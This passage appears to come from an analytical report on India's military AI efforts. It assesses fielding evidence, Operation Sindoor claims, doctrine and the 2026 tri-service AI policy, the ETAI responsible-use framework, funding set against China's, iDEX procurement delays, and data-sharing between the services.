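A launch shows that a product exists, but an outsider cannot tell whether the forces have fielded it without knowing which units have it, whether they use it and who repairs it. The ministry has published little of this. It showed a driver fatigue detector at its symposium, and the army exhibited one again three and a half years later, in February 2026, but neither disclosed at these events how many trucks carry one. The task force's report is not public either, as Trisha Ray notes in an article for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), so outsiders cannot compare the results with the original plan.

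Shinghal proposed a stricter test for AI systems than whether they had been launched. The general argued that the forces should test them in contested field conditions, because dust, smoke and enemy deception confuse sensors, and that a system that works only in controlled conditions is "a liability". Operation Sindoor is the most important item in the official record by that standard, but the main account of how the systems performed there comes from an officer who was responsible for them.

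Later studies add limited confirmation. The retired air vice marshal Prashant Mohan, in *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, calls Sindoor India's first officially acknowledged use of AI for targeting, citing Sahni. Sareen (2025), in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia*, judges that AI "proved pivotal", but relies largely on press and official accounts and concedes that few peer-reviewed studies assess performance in combat. Sareen also repeats India's report of no significant damage to its air or ground assets, although its Chief of Defence Staff had acknowledged by the end of May 2025 that India had lost aircraft.

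At the February summit Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, head of the command that controls India's nuclear weapons, said that AI prediction had helped the army counter a Chinese attempt to overwhelm its positions at Yangtse, on the disputed border, in December 2022. Joshi writes that people had until then assumed the army's warning of the attempt came from the United States. Both explanations could be true, but the army has an obvious reason to prefer its own.

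Some evidence from Sindoor comes from outside the army. Satellite pictures confirmed damage to Pakistani airbases, according to Sareen. But they cannot confirm the army's claim, which is about mobile guns and missile units. Airbases are fixed, so India did not need 26 years of radio records to find them.

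## Where the two views part on doctrine, money and civilian technology

Launches and combat use are the ministry's best evidence that India has military AI. They are weaker evidence against the argument Rajagopalan, Mukherjee and Rajeev made in 2023, when they doubted that the forces were organised to benefit from it. The policy, set of principles and start-up agreement that officials have produced since 2024 are more relevant to that argument.

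### Doctrine and the 2026 AI policy

The co-authors held that new systems would achieve little until the forces changed their doctrine. Military staff had by then been writing about AI for several years. In 2020, the doctrine directorate of Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff produced the *Primer on Artificial Intelligence for Armed Forces*, drawing partly on a discussion paper by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. But a primer only explains a technology to officers new to it. *AI in the Indian Armed Services*, a survey of the forces' separate and joint doctrines, finds that they give AI limited treatment at best, although all three services already use it in some form.

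The complaint was still current in January 2026, when a former vice chief of the army wrote in The Week's *Thinking faster in future wars* that India "still lacks a clearly articulated defence AI doctrine", despite having the council and the agency. The author rejects the idea that India is a laggard in military AI and reports that AI surveillance systems already operate along the borders with China and Pakistan, but worries that each service or vendor will take AI in its own direction. A doctrine would have to settle where AI may assist a decision and where a person must keep absolute control, how the forces test and audit a system before they use it, and who is responsible when it fails.

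Two months later, Pubby (2026) reported in *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* (The Economic Times, 17 March) that the Integrated Defence Staff had drawn up an AI policy for all three services. The policy accepts lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action, as one of the key capabilities of future war, along with drone swarms, AI-powered cyber operations and predictive battlefield analysis. It also calls for close work with industry and universities, and for "meaningful human oversight".

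In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, Bose, a research intern at Security Risks Asia, reviews a paper of the same name from the same headquarters, which is apparently this policy. Bose says the paper also covers logistics, maintenance, training and command support, and treats data infrastructure, secure networks and computing power as basic requirements. Bose likes its breadth but finds little on timetables, budgets or ways of measuring progress, and would have liked more on attacks against the AI systems themselves.

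The policy probably falls short of a doctrine. Suppose a commander has a swarm of attack drones and a report of enemy guns behind a ridge. The commander can learn from the policy that the forces want swarms and that people must oversee them. A doctrine would settle whether an officer approves every target or only an area and a time limit, what the drones do if jamming cuts the link, and who keeps friendly aircraft out of the way. Nothing in Pubby's or Bose's account suggests that the policy covers these questions. It is closer to the joint AI strategy, with goals, fields of use, staffing and ethical limits, that Hooda (2023), a retired lieutenant general, had asked for in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Indian Military*. The ministry can fairly claim to have answered part of the former vice chief's complaint, but the part that matters most to a commander in the field is probably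 still missing.

By May 2026, India was planning a joint doctrine for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, according to an official quoted in DESIDOC's *Newspaper Clippings* (2026), a press digest from DRDO's documentation centre. The doctrine is meant to be the basis for combining data from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals into information commanders can act on. If it specifies who must hand over which data, and how quickly, it will meet the 2023 demand better than the AI policy does.

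### Rules for responsible use

In 2023 Shimona Mohan, who wrote the AI chapter of *Momentous Changes*, described India's approach to responsible military AI as "passive observation", a description that no longer fits very well.

On 17 October 2024 the Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, and the head of DRDO, Samir Kamat, launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework, according to The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024). Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Joshi describes the framework as risk-based, which normally means that a system for aiming weapons must pass stricter checks than one for scheduling truck repairs. The importance of a principle also depends on the system. Privacy, for example, matters a good deal for the face-recognition system that the army has exhibited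 but hardly at all for software that looks for enemy guns.

Three months after the launch, the defence and foreign ministries held a seminar on autonomous weapons in New Delhi. MP-IDSA, as Rajagopalan's former institute is now called, hosted it. The programme in the institute's *India's Approach to AI in the Military Domain and Emerging Technologies* (2025) lists panels on regulation, legal and humanitarian problems, and India's own capability, followed by a closed third day.

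The Government of India then set out its position in its *UNSG Submission*, a 2025 paper for the United Nations secretary-general. It called human judgement and oversight "essential" and accepted that international humanitarian law applies fully to military AI. That law requires armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. India also wanted any regulation to cover uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and to respect each state's jurisdiction. This position leaves India a lot of freedom to build weapons, so it is consistent with a policy that accepts autonomous ones.

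The submission describes the ETAI framework as one India "is developing", although Chauhan and Kamat had already launched it. By October 2026 the wording had changed, and Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament from the ruling party, told a UN committee that India "has developed" the framework, according to Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*. Perhaps the principles came first and the detailed procedures took longer.

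India took an active part in the UN's informal talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, which it co-sponsored. Its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said there that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", as NDTV reported. India presented its framework at a side event the same day.

Enforcement is weaker. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from a think tank on air power, finds that India relies on the internal practices of its defence organisations, with no explicit rules or legal penalties, so a programme manager could ignore the five principles without legal consequences. Gowri contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act and with rules in Brazil and China, but concedes that these do not deal directly with military AI. The comparison therefore doesn't show that India's armed forces are behind others.

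The word "oversight" is also vague. Gowri describes a progression in which people first take part throughout, checking and correcting the system's results, then supervise and step in only when necessary, and finally leave the system to run almost alone. "Oversight" could mean an officer approving each strike or one watching a screen with a stop button. If a swarm finds and attacks a target within seconds, the officer may not have time to press the button. The 2026 policy would have to define "meaningful" for such cases before a commander could apply it.

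### What India has set aside for military AI

In a 2019 order, India's Ministry of Defence gave the AI agency 100 crore rupees (1 billion) a year for five years. Hooda converts the annual sum to 12 million dollars, which makes the five-year total about 60 million. This has to pay for AI projects, infrastructure, data preparation and training across the ministry's organisations. Some reports mistakenly give about 12 million dollars as the total for all five years.

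The order also requires each of the three services to set aside 1 billion rupees a year from its own budget for AI applications. With the agency's money, the total is 4 billion rupees a year, or about 50 million dollars.

The task force recommended 10 billion rupees a year for five years, according to the parliamentary reply reproduced by Indian Defence Industries. The ministry gave the agency a tenth of that, and the services' contributions bring the total to only two-fifths of the recommended amount.

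PRS's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* reports that China's total defence spending in 2024 was 314 billion dollars, 3.6 times India's. This implies that India spent about 87 billion dollars, which is the figure in the table.

| | Rupees a year | Dollars a year (approximate) | Share of India's 2024 defence spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agency | 1 billion | 12 million | 0.014 per cent |
| Agency and three services | 4 billion | 50 million | 0.06 per cent |
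| Task force's proposal | 10 billion | 120 million | 0.14 per cent |

The agency's allocation is about one rupee in every 7,000 of the spending total. The shares are rough because the AI money dates from 2019 to 2024 and the spending total includes paramilitary forces, but no reasonable correction would make them large.

Hooda called India's 50 million dollars "a good initial step, but clearly inadequate", since China was spending more than 30 times as much. The comparison rests on a Georgetown University estimate that China's armed forces spend between 1.6 and 2.7 billion dollars a year on AI, or 32 to 54 times the Indian sum. China's overall defence spending is only 3.6 times India's, so the share of its defence budget going to AI would be roughly nine to 15 times as large.

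That probably overstates the gap. The Georgetown estimate covers research and procurement generally, while the Indian figure covers only the sums named in the order. It leaves out AI work that DRDO pays for from its own budget and AI inside larger purchases, such as drones. But an earmark only permits spending, and the forces may have spent less.

Officials have said little about funding. In August 2022 Bhatt told parliament that the production department had earmarked 1 billion rupees a year for the forces' AI projects, according to the Press Information Bureau. This restated the 2019 allocation, whose five years have since ended, and no newer official total has turned up. Kaur (2026), in *India Eyes ₹300 Crore Defence AI Hub*, reported in April that start-ups including Sarvam were discussing a defence AI centre with the ministry. The proposed centre would cost 3 billion rupees, equal to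 three years of the agency's allocation.

Rajagopalan does not appear to have criticised these sums either. The funding argument comes from Hooda and from Gowri, who thinks both money and skilled staff are short. It still bears on Rajagopalan's case, because cleaning and labelling years of records costs far more than writing a doctrine or lengthening an officer's posting.

Computing power is a related worry. Joshi estimates that India has about 38,000 graphics processors and expects another 20,000 soon, compared with hundreds of thousands in China and millions in the United States. Joshi adds that smaller models can often match larger ones, so the number of processors is a poor measure of military value. According to Gowri, a more practical problem is that suppliers deliver processors so late that they are already out of date.

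### From a start-up's prototype to a purchase

The two sides agree on the aim for civilian technology. Rajagopalan, Mukherjee and Rajeev wanted the forces to work with scientists and entrepreneurs, and the ministry has a scheme for that, called iDEX. The disagreement is over how much the scheme achieves.

iDEX begins with a need that one of the services has written down. Start-ups and other small firms compete to meet it, the scheme helps the winners pay for a prototype, and the service tests the result. An additional programme, ADITI, provides more money for critical technologies, among them AI. Project Ekam grew out of an iDEX request of this kind. But a successful test does not commit the service to buy. The purchase is a separate decision, with its own approvals, price negotiation and contract.

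Products seem to get stuck at that stage. People who know the system describe a blockage, though the army's four signed contracts from 51 iDEX projects in 2024 don't prove one, since some of the other 47 projects were no doubt at too early a stage for the army to buy from them. The former vice chief wrote that start-ups build prototypes quickly and then struggle to turn them into lasting military capability. In *A Halting Turn*, a review of Indian military reform for Carnegie India, Mukherjee (2026) found that firms with products ready to deploy can run into an "archaic, slow and process driven procurement system". Mukherjee, who now directs Carnegie India, is one of Rajagopalan's 2023 co-authors, so this finding restates their position more than it confirms it. Joshi cites a third observer, the technology adviser Subimal Bhattacharji, who also blames the procurement bureaucracy, along with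 rivalry between the services and a dislike of risk.

Delay harms AI more than most equipment. An artillery piece that arrives two years late is still about as useful, but a model trained on the enemy's vehicles and camouflage of two years ago needs retraining before anyone can rely on it. A small company also has to keep paying its engineers in the meantime. If they leave, the service may buy software that nobody at the firm fully understands.

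The ministry has changed some of its purchasing rules. Gowri reports that its purchasing manual, as revised in April 2024, has a procedure for software-heavy programmes that explicitly includes projects whose main product is AI output. Hooda had asked for a separate AI procurement policy a year earlier, and Reddy had asked for new purchasing rules in 2018. In 2025 the Integrated Defence Staff issued a 15-year roadmap of military needs that includes a range of AI uses, so a company can see what the forces may want before it starts building. But Mukherjee's complaint came more than two years after the manual's revision, which suggests that a suitable procedure has not been enough to make officials move faster.

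Officials have some reason for caution. Mukherjee also describes "white labelling", in which an Indian firm imports a foreign system and sells it to the forces under an Indian name. Checking who really designed a product takes time, but relaxing the checks to help honest start-ups would also help firms that relabel imports.

Mukherjee gives the government considerable credit. Officials once distrusted private arms makers but now encourage them. Defence exports have grown from about $60 million to $4 billion in 12 years, and DRDO has 15 joint research centres with industry and universities. Mukherjee still thinks the military and the state companies are too closed to civilians, and suggests background checks, security clearances and even placing outside experts under the Official Secrets Act, India's secrecy law. These proposals add some detail to the 2023 call for data sharing with safeguards.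 Generals can more easily trust engineers with border footage if the law can punish those engineers for leaks.

### Shared models and separate data

In the same parliamentary reply of March 2022, Bhatt said for the government that the services had written data policies, appointed data management officers and set up a joint working group on AI. In February 2023 Hooda wrote that military data was still in "service silos" and that computers could not read all of it. Gowri found in 2025 that defence and intelligence organisations were building their AI separately. In February 2026 Joshi wrote that the services were still not fully integrated, so AI models could not check one service's information against another's.

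Joshi's evidence is the weakest of the three. Part of it is that the air force and navy showed little at the February summit, which could have many explanations. But Hooda and Gowri reached similar conclusions on other grounds, and both recommended common data standards, which suggests the services don't already have them.

Gowri also explains how the services could share data without giving up security. They would agree on common formats and attach a digital signature to each record so the recipient can tell whether anyone has altered it. They could also connect networks of different sensitivity through data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. The army could then send drone pictures to a joint centre without the risk that an intruder there would use the same link to enter the army's network.

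The October 2026 memorandum with Sarvam is the most promising official step. It runs for five years, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026). IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) reports that the work includes decision support, finding targets and combining data as it passes from sensor to weapon, with people keeping oversight of operational decisions. Lessons from one service's project are to be used in the next. A shared model makes it technically easier to combine the services' records, but the services still have to release them.

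Mukherjee sees real progress on jointness in the everyday procedures and operations of the three services, but the theatre commands did not exist in August 2026, despite a deadline. Rajnath Singh and Mukherjee differ on how to create them. Singh said in September 2025 that jointness needs a change of mindset as well as structural reform, and that dialogue would have to resolve the difficulties, according to a report in DESIDOC's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025). Mukherjee thinks the government has left the matter to the services, which have predictably fought over it, and that only a political decision will create the commands. India had discussed a Chief of Defence Staff for 20 years before Modi simply announced one, which supports Mukherjee's view.
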